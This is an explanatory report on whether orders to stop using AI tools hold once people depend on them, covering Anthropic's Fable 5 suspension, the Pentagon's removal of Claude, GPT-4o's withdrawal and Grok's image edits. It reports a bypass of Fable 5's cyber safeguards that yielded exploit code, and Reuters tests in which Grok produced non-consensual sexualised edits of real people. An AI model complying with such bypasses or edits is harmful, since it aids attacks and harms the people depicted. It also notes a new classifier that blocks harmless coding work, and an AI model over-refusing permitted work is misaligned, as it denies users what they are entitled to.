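# Do orders to stop using an AI tool hold once people depend on it?

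## What a stop order is and what it means for one to hold

A stop order is an instruction to stop using or supplying an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Governments have given such orders to companies and to their own departments, employers have given them to staff, and companies that run AI models have withdrawn them from customers. Many of these orders came after the system had become part of people's work, and it is unclear whether a stop order still works once people depend on the system. The answer matters for proposals to pause AI development, because a pause is a stop order intended to be temporary or to last until a stated condition is met. Some proposals would pause the release of frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Others would pause the training of those models or their internal use, which is a developer's use of its own models inside the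 company.

Two orders from 2026 turned out very differently. On 12 June, Anthropic received a US government directive and within hours was shutting off two of its Claude models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). The US military, in contrast, had six months to stop using Claude. About two weeks after that period ended, a senior official said about 90% of classified work had moved elsewhere, according to *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026).

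### Who gives the order and where it acts

Both of those orders came from the same government, so the issuer alone cannot explain the difference. It helps to separate who gives an order from where it takes effect.

Stop orders come from states, employers and providers, the companies that run the models. A state can enforce an order by law and, as a large customer, can also refuse to buy. An employer relies on its authority over staff and its ownership of their equipment. A provider relies on its control of the machines that every request passes through.

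An order to stop using an AI tool can act in four places. The first is the provider's servers. When the company switches a model off there, which is a provider-side suspension, the order doesn't depend on users' cooperation because they have nothing left to use. The exception is an open-weight model, whose trained parameters people can download and run on their own machines, because those copies keep running after the developer's servers are switched off. The second place is the network or the app store. A state can have internet companies block a service or have stores remove its app, while the model keeps serving users outside the country. The third is an organisation's own systems. An employer can close accounts and remove software from work laptops, but it has no control over employees' personal phones. The fourth is individual conduct. A written rule tells people not to use the tool,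 but nothing technical prevents them. Written rules and removals from an organisation's systems are user-side orders, which require people or organisations to stop while the model itself keeps running.

The combination of issuer and control point can produce results the issuer did not expect. A state issued the June directive, which took effect on a provider's servers. According to CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order*, the directive told Anthropic to cut off foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, but did not demand a general shutdown. Anthropic cut off everybody to be sure of complying. This is the reverse of leakage, which is continued use of a forbidden system, beyond what the order permits, after the order takes effect.

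The military order applied to the military's own systems and, through contracts, to other companies. Michigan Public's *President Trump bans U.S. government from using Anthropic* (2026) quotes a post in which Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth declared that "effective immediately" no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic. The military itself got a phase-out period, during which use could lawfully continue. The decision therefore set two deadlines, and a soldier using Claude in April was not breaking the order. Anyone who claims that an order was broken has to specify which deadline they mean.

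### What makes a tool embedded

A tool is embedded when it is built into routines, software or approvals so deeply that removing it means redoing other work. Habit is the mildest form. Someone who drafts every memo with a chatbot has to relearn drafting without it or get used to another one, which brings some irritation and a few slow weeks. Custom workflows are harder to replace. Over months, a team collects prompts, templates and automated steps that suit one model, and another model may give worse answers to the same instructions until somebody rewrites them.

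Other firms have also built software on top of the model. Axios' *Pentagon blacklists Anthropic, labels AI company "supply chain risk"* (2026) reports that Palantir, a software company with large defence contracts, used Claude for its most sensitive military work and would probably need a deal with one of Anthropic's competitors to replace it. Security approvals slow the switch further, because an organisation that handles secrets has to examine a replacement before giving it access to them. Contracts can also tie a buyer to a tool if the buyer has paid in advance or has promised its own customers a product that runs on it.

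Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026) described Claude as already widely embedded in military and national security platforms when the six months began. One defence official admitted to Axios that disentangling Claude would be a "huge pain in the ass".

The Pentagon case suggests that a deeply built-in tool can be removed sooner than one that is less built in. Emil Michael, the under secretary who gave the 90% figure, told reporters that all the work on Palantir's software had moved "months ago", ahead of the rest. If that is right, a plausible reason is that one company owns the software. It does one large and expensive piece of engineering, and everyone who uses the product moves with it. Nobody can change people's habits centrally in this way, even though each habit is easy to change.

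### The Collingridge dilemma

The worry that control comes too late is older than modern AI. David Collingridge, who worked on technology policy at the University of Aston, gave it its best-known form in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He reasoned that people can avoid a technology's harms only if they know about or foresee them and can still change the technology. These two conditions rarely hold together. *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, by Genus and Stirling, quotes his explanation that in the early stages "not enough can be known about its harmful social consequences" to justify controlling the technology. Later the harms are plain, but "control has become costly and slow".

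Collingridge's example was the car. In 1908 it would have been easy to change how people built and used cars, but nobody could foresee air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. By the time everyone could see these effects, cars were embedded in the whole society and change was very hard. Croy (1996) explains in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* that technologies grow dependent on one another, so changing one means changing many others.

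AI models that run on a provider's servers fit the second half of the dilemma only in part, because controlling them can be "costly" without being "slow". Withdrawing a car design from the roads takes decades, whereas Anthropic could begin withdrawing a model on the day the order came, even though it described the model as deployed to hundreds of millions of people. The withdrawal still disrupted customers, who had to rearrange their work without notice.

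Collingridge advised favouring decisions that are easy to correct, keeping several options open and managing entrenchment before it sets in. Michael came to much the same view after the fact, telling reporters that the Pentagon had been wrong to be "solely reliant on one model", whatever the merits of the quarrel with Anthropic. But this approach is less helpful to anyone who wants a pause, because an organisation with several models can easily give up any one of them, and an order to do so does little to reduce what it can do with AI.

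Croy's main objection to the dilemma is that it wrongly assumes people either know too little to act or learn enough only when it is too late. Nobody could forecast the effects of the car in 1908, but people could say a good deal about the electric car in 1990. With most technologies, people can predict some of the effects in advance, though less than they will know in hindsight. Croy adds that Collingridge's own remedy, flexibility, also needs forecasts, because it costs money and nobody can decide how much to spend on it without some idea of how bad the errors will be.

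The objection seems sound, and the June directive supports it. Anthropic understood the government to be concerned about a way of bypassing the safeguards that limit Fable 5's help with cybersecurity tasks. The company, government bodies and outside testers had spent thousands of hours attacking those safeguards before launch. They knew what kind of harm to look for, and the later dispute was over how much of it there was. But Croy's point weakens only the first half of the dilemma. A better forecast gives a government grounds to act sooner, but doesn't make the tool easier to remove if the government waits.

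### Four outcomes and a way to count them

Once an order takes effect, people may stop using the tool, some may keep using it despite the order, or the work may move to another AI system that the order does not cover. These three outcomes often occur together in one office. The fourth possibility is that a court or the issuer reverses the order, which is little evidence of whether anyone obeyed it. An appeals court upheld the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic in September 2026 (Federal Times, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). If the court had struck it down, the duty to stop would have ended regardless of how well the removal was going.

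People who ask whether an order held tend to look only at use of the forbidden tool. A simple sum shows why that can mislead:

capability retained = e + s × q

Here e is the share of former users who evade the order, s is the share who switch to a substitute, and q is the quality of the substitute relative to the original, so q = 1 means equally good. Evaders keep the full benefit, and switchers keep a fraction q of it. The rest, a share of 1 − e − s, give up AI for this work and keep none of the benefit.

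In a hypothetical office, 100 people all use an AI tool that their employer then bans. Ten keep using it in secret, 80 switch to a rival product that is nine-tenths as good, and ten stop using AI. Use of the banned tool has fallen by 90%, but the office keeps 0.10 + 0.80 × 0.9 = 0.82, or 82%, of the capability the tool gave it. Of the 18% lost, ten percentage points come from the people who stopped using AI and eight from the weaker product. The table varies this example.

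| Invented case | e | s | q | Fall in use of the banned tool | Fall in capability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The office above | 10% | 80% | 0.9 | 90% | 18% |
| Every evader switches instead | 0% | 90% | 0.9 | 100% | 19% |
| Weak substitute | 10% | 80% | 0.3 | 90% | 66% |
| No substitute | 10% | 0% | none | 90% | 90% |
| Better substitute | 10% | 80% | 1.1 | 90% | 2% |

If a good substitute exists and the evaders would take it, catching all of them lowers the office's capability by only one more point. The order's effect on capability depends far more on s and q than on enforcement.

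Whether substitution counts as failure depends on what the order was for. The Pentagon wanted to get rid of one supplier, so substitution was the plan. *Pentagon's ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals* (Stone, 2026) describes small AI companies that had struggled for attention as "suddenly fielding calls", which implies that generals and combatant commanders were calling them by April. An order meant to keep a dangerous capability out of use has to reduce total use of that capability across all products, so it fails if users switch to a rival product of similar strength, even if every user obeys it.

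Officials disagree about q. Michael said that military users of Palantir's Maven system liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude, which would put q above 1. Another official told Vincent that they paid for Claude privately and could do in 20 minutes at home what would take four hours on government systems. On speed alone, that would put q at about one twelfth. Neither remark is a measurement, and Michael had an obvious interest in the migration looking good. The official attributed the gap to missing connections, because the Pentagon's GenAI.mil platform offered no way to build agents (programs that carry out tasks in several steps) or to use the model inside an email inbox. So q depends on what a model is connected to as well as on the model itself, and it can rise after an order as people rebuild those connections.

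The formula is also crude because it counts all users equally. The heaviest users have the most to lose and are probably the most likely to evade the order, so if a tenth of users evade it, they could account for much more than a tenth of the use. The formula also assumes that evaders keep the tool's full benefit, but someone using a private account may lack the files and connections that made the tool worth having.

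### Why leakage is hard to measure

Of the three quantities, e is the hardest to measure. People who break a rule at work have good reason not to mention it, and the officials who told Vincent about their use of AI spoke only on condition of anonymity. Even a frank answer can be hard to classify. The official with the private Claude account used a home computer and their own money, but did not say whether the work was personal or for the government. An order to the government would not apply to personal work, and government work would count as leakage only if the order covered employees' own accounts as well as official systems.

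Surveys make this even less clear because many ask about unapproved use, often called "shadow AI", which includes both tools an employer has forbidden and tools it has simply never approved. A worker who defies a written ban and a worker whose company has no policy may both answer yes, but only the first has broken a stop order. Surveys can therefore report high unapproved use even when very few workers are defying bans. Fear of discipline also leads workers to underreport, and there is no reason to expect this to cancel out the overcounting caused by loose wording.

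News coverage probably makes stop orders look weaker than they are, because reporters are more likely to write about an order that failed or ended up in court than one people quietly obeyed. Official statements tend to make orders look stronger, since they come from the people responsible for compliance. They can also be vague about what they count. Michael's "about 90%" referred to classified systems, but he did not specify whether it was a share of programs, users or requests. If it was a share of programs and the remaining tenth were the busiest, much more than a tenth of the use could have remained.

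Providers' own records would avoid some of these problems because they show which accounts kept sending requests after a deadline. But they cannot show whether a customer who left went to a competitor or gave up AI, and they don't cover copies of open-weight models that people run themselves. A fall in requests also doesn't prove that the order caused it, since users often move to newer products anyway. Separating the order's effect from that movement requires a comparable group that was free to continue.

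## When the provider switches a model or feature off

The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June 2026 is the clearest case of a stop order carried out on a provider's own servers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) gives the fullest account of it. Anthropic released the two, which share an underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, a programme for finding weaknesses in software with Anthropic's strongest models.

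### Nineteen days in June

According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), an administration official said the US government had first sought a voluntary pause in the release and failed to get one. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before it could supply either model abroad or to foreign nationals inside the United States, with financial and civil penalties for not complying. The letter arrived at 5:21pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June and did not explain the security concern in any detail.

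The concern came from a report by Amazon researchers, who had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Because the order took effect at once and Anthropic had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time, it cut off everyone. Anthropic's less powerful models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available (Fortune, 2026).

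The government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations on 26 June. It lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned to users worldwide on 1 July, nineteen days after the order.

The pause did not end on the terms officials had first described. On 12 June an official told Axios that the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security systems, perhaps within a few weeks. Stanciuc (2026), in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return*, reported different terms, under which Anthropic agreed to search for security risks and deal with them, to tell the government about malicious activity, and to help write standards for later models. These commitments cover the company's conduct and don't show whether the government's systems had been hardened. A pause meant to last until a condition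 is met can evidently end through negotiation over something else.

### How a hosted model is switched off

A hosted model's parameters stay on machines run by the provider or a cloud company. The user's software sends text over the internet, along with the model's name and a key that identifies the account. The server checks that the account may use that model, runs it and sends back an answer. The provider withdraws a model by refusing requests that name it.

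In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the developer Willison (2026) published the log of a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute through Anthropic's programming interface. The 36th greeting got a reply just before 9:58pm Eastern. The 37th, a minute later and more than four and a half hours after the order arrived, got an error message saying that Fable 5 was not available and to use Opus 4.8. FeedBagel's *US export control directive forces Anthropic to disable Fable 5* quotes another user, who lost access at around 10:05pm while writing a blog post about the order.

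Products built on the model lost it at the same time, because they only pass users' requests to it. Kilo, which sells a coding tool, had offered Fable 5 since the day of its release, and Kilo's *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos* describes it as especially popular for code review. After the shutdown, Kilo could only point users to other models. devtake's *Days after opening Fable 5 to the public* told developers that anything they had connected to Fable 5 was already returning errors and that they should switch to Opus 4.8 or Sonnet 4.6.

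Amazon's AWS, Google Cloud and Microsoft Foundry also sell access to Claude models, and their customers send requests to the reseller's platform. A suspension is complete only when the model is off on every platform that serves it, so a slow or careless reseller could leave it available despite an order. Platforms do not all change access at the same time. On 1 July Anthropic restored Fable 5 in its own products, while the three resellers were to follow "as quickly as possible". But each reseller has a contract with Anthropic and a legal department, and getting three large companies to act is a much smaller task than getting millions of users to do so.

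### Whether anyone kept using the models

There is no public evidence that anyone used Fable 5 or Mythos 5 between the night of 12 June and the partial restoration on 26 June. This doesn't prove that nobody did, because Anthropic and its resellers haven't published their request logs. But working access to such a widely discussed model would have been hard to keep secret for two weeks, and the recorded failures are consistent with a complete shutdown.

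The closest thing to leakage was use between the order and the cut-off. The order applied immediately, so any foreign national who used either model that Friday evening technically did so after the deadline. Anthropic needed the time to decide what to do and to carry it out, and nobody seems to have treated the delay as a breach.

Some Glasswing partners also continued to use an older model, Mythos Preview, which predates Mythos 5 and which the order did not cover. Several companies told Bloomberg they still had it, according to heise online's *Anthropic's AI Mythos*, though only Dragos, a security consultancy, and Cisco, which makes network equipment, confirmed this officially. Mythos Preview was probably a good substitute. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the roughly 50 original partners used it to find more than 10,000 serious security flaws in about two months.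 Other participants, including an EU cybersecurity agency, did lose access after the order.

The US National Security Agency (NSA) is harder to classify. Defense One's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that some of the agency's analysts learned on a Friday that they would lose the model, but left it unclear whether this was 12 June or a week later. If it was the later date, some official use outlasted the public shutdown. However, the directive applied to foreign nationals, so it did not forbid American analysts to use the model. Anthropic said that it had disabled the models for customers, but the directive did not require it to stop its American staff from using them internally.

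### What the stop kept out of reach

Evasion was therefore close to zero, but the order seems to have taken away very little capability for the behaviour that prompted it. Anthropic gave the tasks from the Amazon report to other models. Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, could all identify the same vulnerabilities as Fable 5. All eight models that Anthropic tried, including the small and much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the code exploiting the single vulnerability. For this behaviour, q in the formula above was about 1, so anyone who wanted to do what the report described could have switched models and lost nothing.

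Anthropic had a strong interest in this result because it was arguing for the return of its own product. The test also shows only that other models could match Fable 5 on the particular flaws in the report, not that the same bypass could never have led to something worse. The result doesn't extend to Mythos 5, which the order also removed. Anthropic says Mythos 5 can find and exploit vulnerabilities more effectively than any other model, and the suspension did withhold that ability, but only from a small group of vetted defenders. Forrester's *Total Recall* notes that prominent security professionals asked the government to reverse the action.

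During the nineteen days, Anthropic trained an improved classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests to the main model. It now blocks the technique in the Amazon report more than 99% of the time, and blocked requests go to Opus 4.8. Ordinary programmers also have harmless requests blocked more often during routine coding and debugging. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, advised businesses to expect this and not to treat the restored model as the one they had lost. If Opus 4.8 could do the same work all along, as Anthropic maintained, it is doubtful that the new classifier made anyone much safer.

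### Where the users went

The best available figures come from OpenRouter, a service developers use to send requests to hundreds of models from different companies. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a post on an independent blog, added up OpenRouter's weekly traffic in tokens, the fragments of words that models process. The last column below shows each week's total multiplied by Anthropic's share.

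| Week of June 2026 | All traffic (trillion tokens) | Anthropic's share | Anthropic's traffic (trillion tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2–8, before the release | 24 | 19.1% | 4.6 |
| 9–15, release and shutdown | 29 | 20.7% | 6.0 |
| 16–22 | 32 | 17.7% | 5.7 |
| 23–29 | 32 | 17.6% | 5.6 |

The post concludes that Anthropic's share fell by 3.1 percentage points in two weeks and that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, gained most of it. The 3.1-point drop is correct if measured from the week of Fable 5's release, when curiosity about the model had pushed traffic up. Measured from the week before, Anthropic's share fell by only 1.5 points, and its traffic grew by about a fifth. Most of the people who lost Fable 5 may have gone back to Opus 4.8, as the error message suggested, but figures grouped by company cannot confirm this.

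The case that developers turned to GLM-5.2 to replace Fable 5 is weaker than it looks. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June at about a tenth of Fable 5's price, and a cheap, capable new model would have drawn traffic even if Fable 5 had stayed available. The timing also points to the launch as the main cause. Traffic to the older GLM-5.1 was about 63 billion tokens a day in early June. On Monday 15 June, the first working day without Fable 5, it was 50 billion, and it jumped to 231 billion only on the Tuesday, when Z.ai announced the new version. If developers had urgently needed a replacement, some should have switched to GLM-5.1 on the Monday. The post also gives GLM a share of zero before the launch, although 63 billion tokens a day is nearly 2% of the week's traffic, so the rise to 6.7% was smaller than it appears.

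OpenRouter's customers have chosen a service that makes switching easy. Kilo, whose gateway offers over 500 models, reported that MiniMax M3, another Chinese open-weight model, had become the third most popular model among its users on OpenRouter after the news. Kilo makes money by selling access to many models and was urging readers to try them.

Broader business data show no lasting loss of customers. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis*, which draws on spending records from a corporate payments company, found that 43.5% of US businesses paid Anthropic in July, up 1.1 percentage points from June. That figure includes any firms that kept paying but used the product less, so it measures retention better than use. *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users* reports that Anthropic's revenue growth suffered in June, largely because of the order, and then rebounded. Because everyone lost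 the model on the same evening, none of these sources can isolate the effect of the suspension.

All of this is weak evidence about tools that people depend on, because Fable 5 had been public for only three days. Hardly anyone had rewritten prompts for it, got security approval for it or forgotten how to work without it, and the model most of them had been using was still available. The suspension shows that a provider can stop almost all use of a hosted model within hours, but not what would happen if hospitals or banks had used the model in their daily work for two years.

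It may also have made the next such order easier for customers to cope with, because those who take the risk seriously will keep a substitute ready. McCann quotes Alex Szabo, founder of TeakCharge, advising businesses to "plan a second model into the contract". Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that Anthropic has told investors similar government action could happen again.

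### GPT-4o and the users who wanted it back

OpenAI's withdrawal of GPT-4o is a better test of attachment, because people had been talking to that model for more than a year. On 7 August 2025 the company launched GPT-5 and removed GPT-4o and other older models from ChatGPT's menu, so users could no longer choose them. Many were furious. Some had built routines around GPT-4o, and others missed its warmth and described the change as losing a friend. Within a day Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that paying subscribers would get GPT-4o back, and within a week they had.

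Users could not reach OpenAI's servers, so they pressured the company instead of evading the shutdown. OpenAI had acted on its own initiative and was free to reverse its decision. Anthropic was not free to do the same in June 2026, however much its customers complained, because it faced penalties. Whether a provider maintains a suspension therefore depends on its reasons for doing so. A suspension maintained for commercial reasons can end within a day if enough subscribers threaten to leave.

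OpenAI's second attempt to withdraw GPT-4o from ChatGPT held. It announced the retirement in late January 2026 and carried it out on 13 February despite renewed protest. By the time of the announcement, the company said, only 0.1% of users were choosing the model on a given day. That figure partly reflects restricted access, because free users had not been able to choose GPT-4o since August, and 0.1% of ChatGPT's audience could still be several hundred thousand people. Even so, OpenAI gave two weeks' notice this time and had spent the intervening months adjusting the newer models' personality in response to complaints. The substitute had improved, and most people had moved to it before the retirement. The retirement was also partial, since OpenAI left GPT-4o available to developers through the API at that point.

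### Grok and the difficulty of stopping one kind of use

Switching off one of a model's capabilities is harder than switching off the whole model. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok, xAI's chatbot, to edit photographs of real people to make them appear undressed or in tiny bikinis. Most of the targets were women, and some were children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, later estimated from a sample that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days.

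On 9 January 2026, Grok's image tools on X became available only to paying subscribers, but the separate Grok app still produced images for non-subscribers. Indonesia blocked Grok on 10 January, and Malaysia did the same the next day. On 14 January, X announced that Grok's account on the platform would no longer edit pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing for any user, including paying subscribers.

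Reuters then tested whether this had worked. Nine of its reporters in the United States and Britain uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked the Grok chatbot to make them sexualised or humiliating, often adding that the person shown had not consented. Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests in mid-January and 29 of 43, about two thirds, near the end of the month. Competing chatbots refused similar requests. Grok's account on X was meanwhile posting fewer such pictures publicly, so the limits had some effect, but mostly on what strangers could see. The tests were small and the reporters were trying to get a bad result, so the results don't show how often ordinary users succeeded.

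xAI's block on sexualised editing leaks because its systems have to judge every picture and instruction in every product that includes the image tool, and people can phrase the same request in endless ways. Anthropic's servers only had to match a name to withdraw Fable 5. Anthropic's new classifier has the same difficulty as xAI's filter, though with a narrower target, and its success rate is above 99% partly because it also refuses a good deal of innocent work. xAI could have avoided the problem by switching off all photo editing until the filter worked, but that would have meant losing a popular feature.

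The country blocks were less targeted and did not last. Malaysia restored access on 23 January and Indonesia on 1 February, both after assurances from the company, and Indonesia said it would block Grok again if the violations returned. Reuters ran its second round of tests after Malaysia had restored access. Its reporters were not in Malaysia, where the filter may have been stricter, but the results give little reason to think the company's assurances meant the problem was fixed.

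### Shutdowns during China's university entrance exam

Chinese companies have switched off a feature more cleanly, for a few days at a time. During the national university entrance exam in June 2025, which more than 13 million students took, several popular chatbots stopped answering questions about photos of exam papers. Bloomberg reported that Tencent's Yuanbao and Moonshot's Kimi disabled picture recognition during exam hours and told users this was to keep the exam fair. Alibaba's Qwen and ByteDance's Doubao still accepted pictures but refused to answer when the picture showed a test paper.

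Several things made this stop easier to keep. Everyone knew when it would end, so there was little point in protesting as users had done to bring back GPT-4o. The rival companies acted together, so students could not switch to the most convenient substitutes. The rule was also simple enough for Yuanbao and Kimi to enforce, because they rejected all pictures and did not have to identify which ones were exam questions. University students with ordinary homework lost the feature too, and some complained online.

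How much cheating the shutdown prevented is unknown. Exam halls already ban phones and search candidates, so the shutdown was a backup to strong existing safeguards. The companies have not published how many pictures of exam papers they rejected.

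## Removing Claude from the US government

Anthropic could not switch off the Claude models inside the US military's systems the way it later switched off Fable 5. Once it hands a model over to the Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, or to one of the department's main contractors, it cannot alter the model, shut it down or see what people ask it. Judge Rita Lin, who heard one of Anthropic's two lawsuits over the government's decision, treated these facts as undisputed in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Government staff and contractors had to remove Claude themselves, and Anthropic could not check whether they had.

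### What the order said

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its limits but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth gave the company until 5pm on 27 February to accept the Pentagon's terms. Anthropic publicly refused on 26 February.

At 3:47pm on 27 February, President Trump posted that every federal agency must "immediately cease" all use of Anthropic's technology. In the same post he allowed a six-month phase-out for "Agencies like the Department of War" that were using the products "at various levels". It was unclear whether a civilian department with a few hundred Claude accounts also had six months or had to stop immediately.

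A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that he was having Anthropic designated a supply-chain risk and that military contractors could no longer do any business with it. Although the military had been ordered to give up Claude, he wrote that Anthropic would keep serving the Pentagon for up to six months, and Trump had threatened the company with civil and criminal consequences if it was unhelpful during that time.

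The formal designation followed on 3 March and rested on two statutes. 10 U.S.C. § 3252 lets the defence secretary keep a supplier out of national security systems when an "adversary" might sabotage them, and 41 U.S.C. § 4713 covers the risk that "any person" might manipulate information technology that an agency buys. Fortune (2026) reported that the Pentagon announced the designation as "effective immediately", but a separate memo from the department's chief information officer gave all its branches 180 days to remove Anthropic's products from their systems and networks. Judge Lin dates the memo to 5 March. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on an appeals court's opinion, dates it to 6 March and adds that removal was to happen "as soon as practical". The Pentagon's deadline was therefore 1 or 2 September, a few days after Trump's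 six months ran out on 27 August.

### Civilian agencies

Several civilian agencies acted on the Friday of Trump's post. The General Services Administration, which buys technology for much of the government, told agencies that its shared AI platform would suspend all Anthropic models immediately. The Office of Personnel Management blocked access to Claude, and the director of the Federal Housing Finance Agency announced that the agency was ending all use of it. State Department officials told colleagues to cancel everything with Anthropic "ASAP" and to remove the company as a subcontractor.

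Judge Lin found that eight agencies besides the Pentagon had ordered an end to the use of Claude, most of them within hours. Her own chronology is slightly slower, with the Nuclear Regulatory Commission acting on the Saturday and the Treasury on the Monday. Treasury staff lost access to the models by the end of that week, which is still very quick for a government department giving up software.

Other agencies took provisional steps. The Department of Veterans Affairs suspended Claude on 3 March "until further guidance". The Department of Health and Human Services announced that it would disable its version and asked employees to identify what depended on Claude and what could replace it. Lin found no proof of a final decision at either department, or at the Commerce Department, the Securities and Exchange Commission or NASA. Some of the other agencies Anthropic had sued took no relevant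 action. They may have been waiting for instructions, or they may have made little use of Claude.

Most of the fast removals were simple. When staff reach a chatbot through a central platform, a few administrators can withdraw it from everyone. The Department of Homeland Security's leaders went further and ordered firewall blocks on Anthropic's tools. These steps show that agencies ended official access, but they are weaker evidence of whether employees stopped using the tools on their own phones.

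The government also soon returned to Anthropic. In April, according to news reports that Lin cites, the White House budget office began setting up procedures for agencies to use Anthropic's Mythos model, and NASA and the NSA began deploying it. NASA had cut off at least some of its access to Anthropic's services only weeks earlier. The NSA is part of the Pentagon, which was supposed to be removing the company's products from all its networks. Defense One reported that some NSA analysts lost access to Mythos 5 in June because of new White House limits on the model. The supply-chain designation had been in force for three months by then and had not stopped the NSA from using Mythos.

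### Why the Pentagon needed longer

US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, and from March 2025 the Pentagon had a special version for national security work. Claude was the first AI model approved for classified military networks, and units that wanted a frontier model for secret work had no other supplier until the week of Trump's order. Michigan Public reported that xAI won approval for classified settings that week.

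Palantir's Maven Smart System, which provides intelligence analysis and helps with weapons targeting, was the hardest case. Two people familiar with Maven told Reuters that many of its prompts and workflows had been built with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, according to a March article carried by Air Force Times. One source expected Palantir to have to rebuild parts of the software.

Connecting a different model to a system like this is the easy step. Engineers then have to test the old prompts on the new model. A prompt that reliably produced a table from Claude may produce a paragraph from another model, and the next step in the workflow may be unable to read it. Engineers then have to rewrite the prompt and retest the whole workflow. Agents take more work because a small difference in how a model chooses its next action can change everything that follows.

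The replacement also needs approval. According to Judge Lin, cloud providers and the Pentagon vet each new Claude model by running security tests, giving it prompts that resemble real tasks, and comparing its answers with those of earlier models and of people. Joe Saunders, chief executive of the contractor RunSafe Security, told Reuters that certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Another contractor said only that it could take months.

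If Saunders's estimate had applied to the whole migration, the work would have run into 2027, but Michael gave his 90% figure a little over six months after the order. The estimate probably describes the normal queue, and the Pentagon can move a job to the front, which is what Vincent implies by calling the migration "fast-tracked". xAI already had its clearance, which also helped, and Palantir had contracts worth up to $1 billion or more to protect. How much testing the department skipped, if any, is unknown. If it did skip some to save time, the switch from Claude may later lead to errors in the new systems.

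### Slow-rolling

The March article is the best account of how people inside the Pentagon reacted to the order. A technologist there told Reuters that some staff were "slow-rolling" the change because they were still using Claude to create automated workflows. This added to the work of removing Claude during the months set aside for it. Developers did not want to lose the agents they had built to search large amounts of data. One contractor said career IT staff hated the decision because they had "finally gotten operators comfortable using AI". The contractor also considered Claude the best model and complained that xAI's Grok often gave different answers to the same question.

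The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to delay, betting that the government and Anthropic would settle before the six months were up. The bet was sensible at the time. On 4 March, the day after the designation, Michael emailed Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the two sides were "very close".

A simple calculation shows why an agency might wait. Suppose that removing the tool costs C, that missing the deadline costs a further L, and that there is a probability p of a settlement that makes removal unnecessary. An agency that starts at once pays C. One that waits pays C + L, but only if no settlement comes, so it can expect to pay:

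(1 − p) × (C + L)

Waiting is cheaper than removing the tool now whenever L, the penalty for lateness, is less than C × p/(1 − p), where C is the cost of removal and p is the probability of a settlement. If the chance of a settlement is 50%, waiting is cheaper unless the penalty exceeds the entire cost of removal. Waiting also lets the agency keep using a tool it likes. Anyone who issues a stop order while still negotiating should expect some delay.

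Individual employees have more reason to comply quickly than their agencies' technology chiefs do. One official told Reuters that staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". An employee who is told to stop using a chatbot would take most of the penalty for refusing, and has to do almost none of the work of rebuilding software. A technology chief has to find the money and engineers for that work, and so has more reason to wait and see whether the order survives.

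The same official said staff had in some cases gone back to searching large datasets by hand, with tools such as Microsoft Excel, instead of asking Claude. These people belong to neither e nor s in the formula from the first section, because they neither evaded the order nor switched to another AI system, but lost the capability, at least until a replacement arrived.

Reuters spoke to people who were willing to complain anonymously, and gave no estimate of how many of their colleagues were delaying. Delay was also lawful in March. An employee who used Claude through the spring and switched to another model in August would have met the deadline with time to spare.

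### Contractors

Private companies often moved faster than the Pentagon did. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that Alexander Harstrick, managing partner of the investment firm J2 Ventures, told CNBC within days that ten of its companies had stopped using Claude for defence work and were replacing it. They had no six-month grace period, since Hegseth's post applied to contractors immediately, and a small company with one large military customer can't risk losing that customer by testing the order.

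The effect spread beyond defence. More than a hundred business customers told Anthropic they were worried about being associated with it, and one partner switched to a competitor's model for a contract with the Food and Drug Administration. Trade associations told Judge Lin that their members had work containing Claude's output and no clear guidance on what to do with it.

Much of the removal went further than the formal rules required. Hegseth had forbidden contractors "any commercial activity" with Anthropic, but the department did not enforce a ban that broad. By 8 April it had barred contractors from using Anthropic as a subcontractor on Pentagon work but left them free to use Claude for other customers, according to the D.C. Circuit's order of that date in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). A company that does both kinds of work may still prefer a complete ban,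 because forbidding Claude everywhere is easier than proving that none of its code ended up in a military product. After the Pentagon won in the appeals court in September, lawyers at Blank Rome advised contractors to consider giving up Anthropic's products entirely, in Law360's *What Anthropic Security Ruling Means For Gov't Contractors*.

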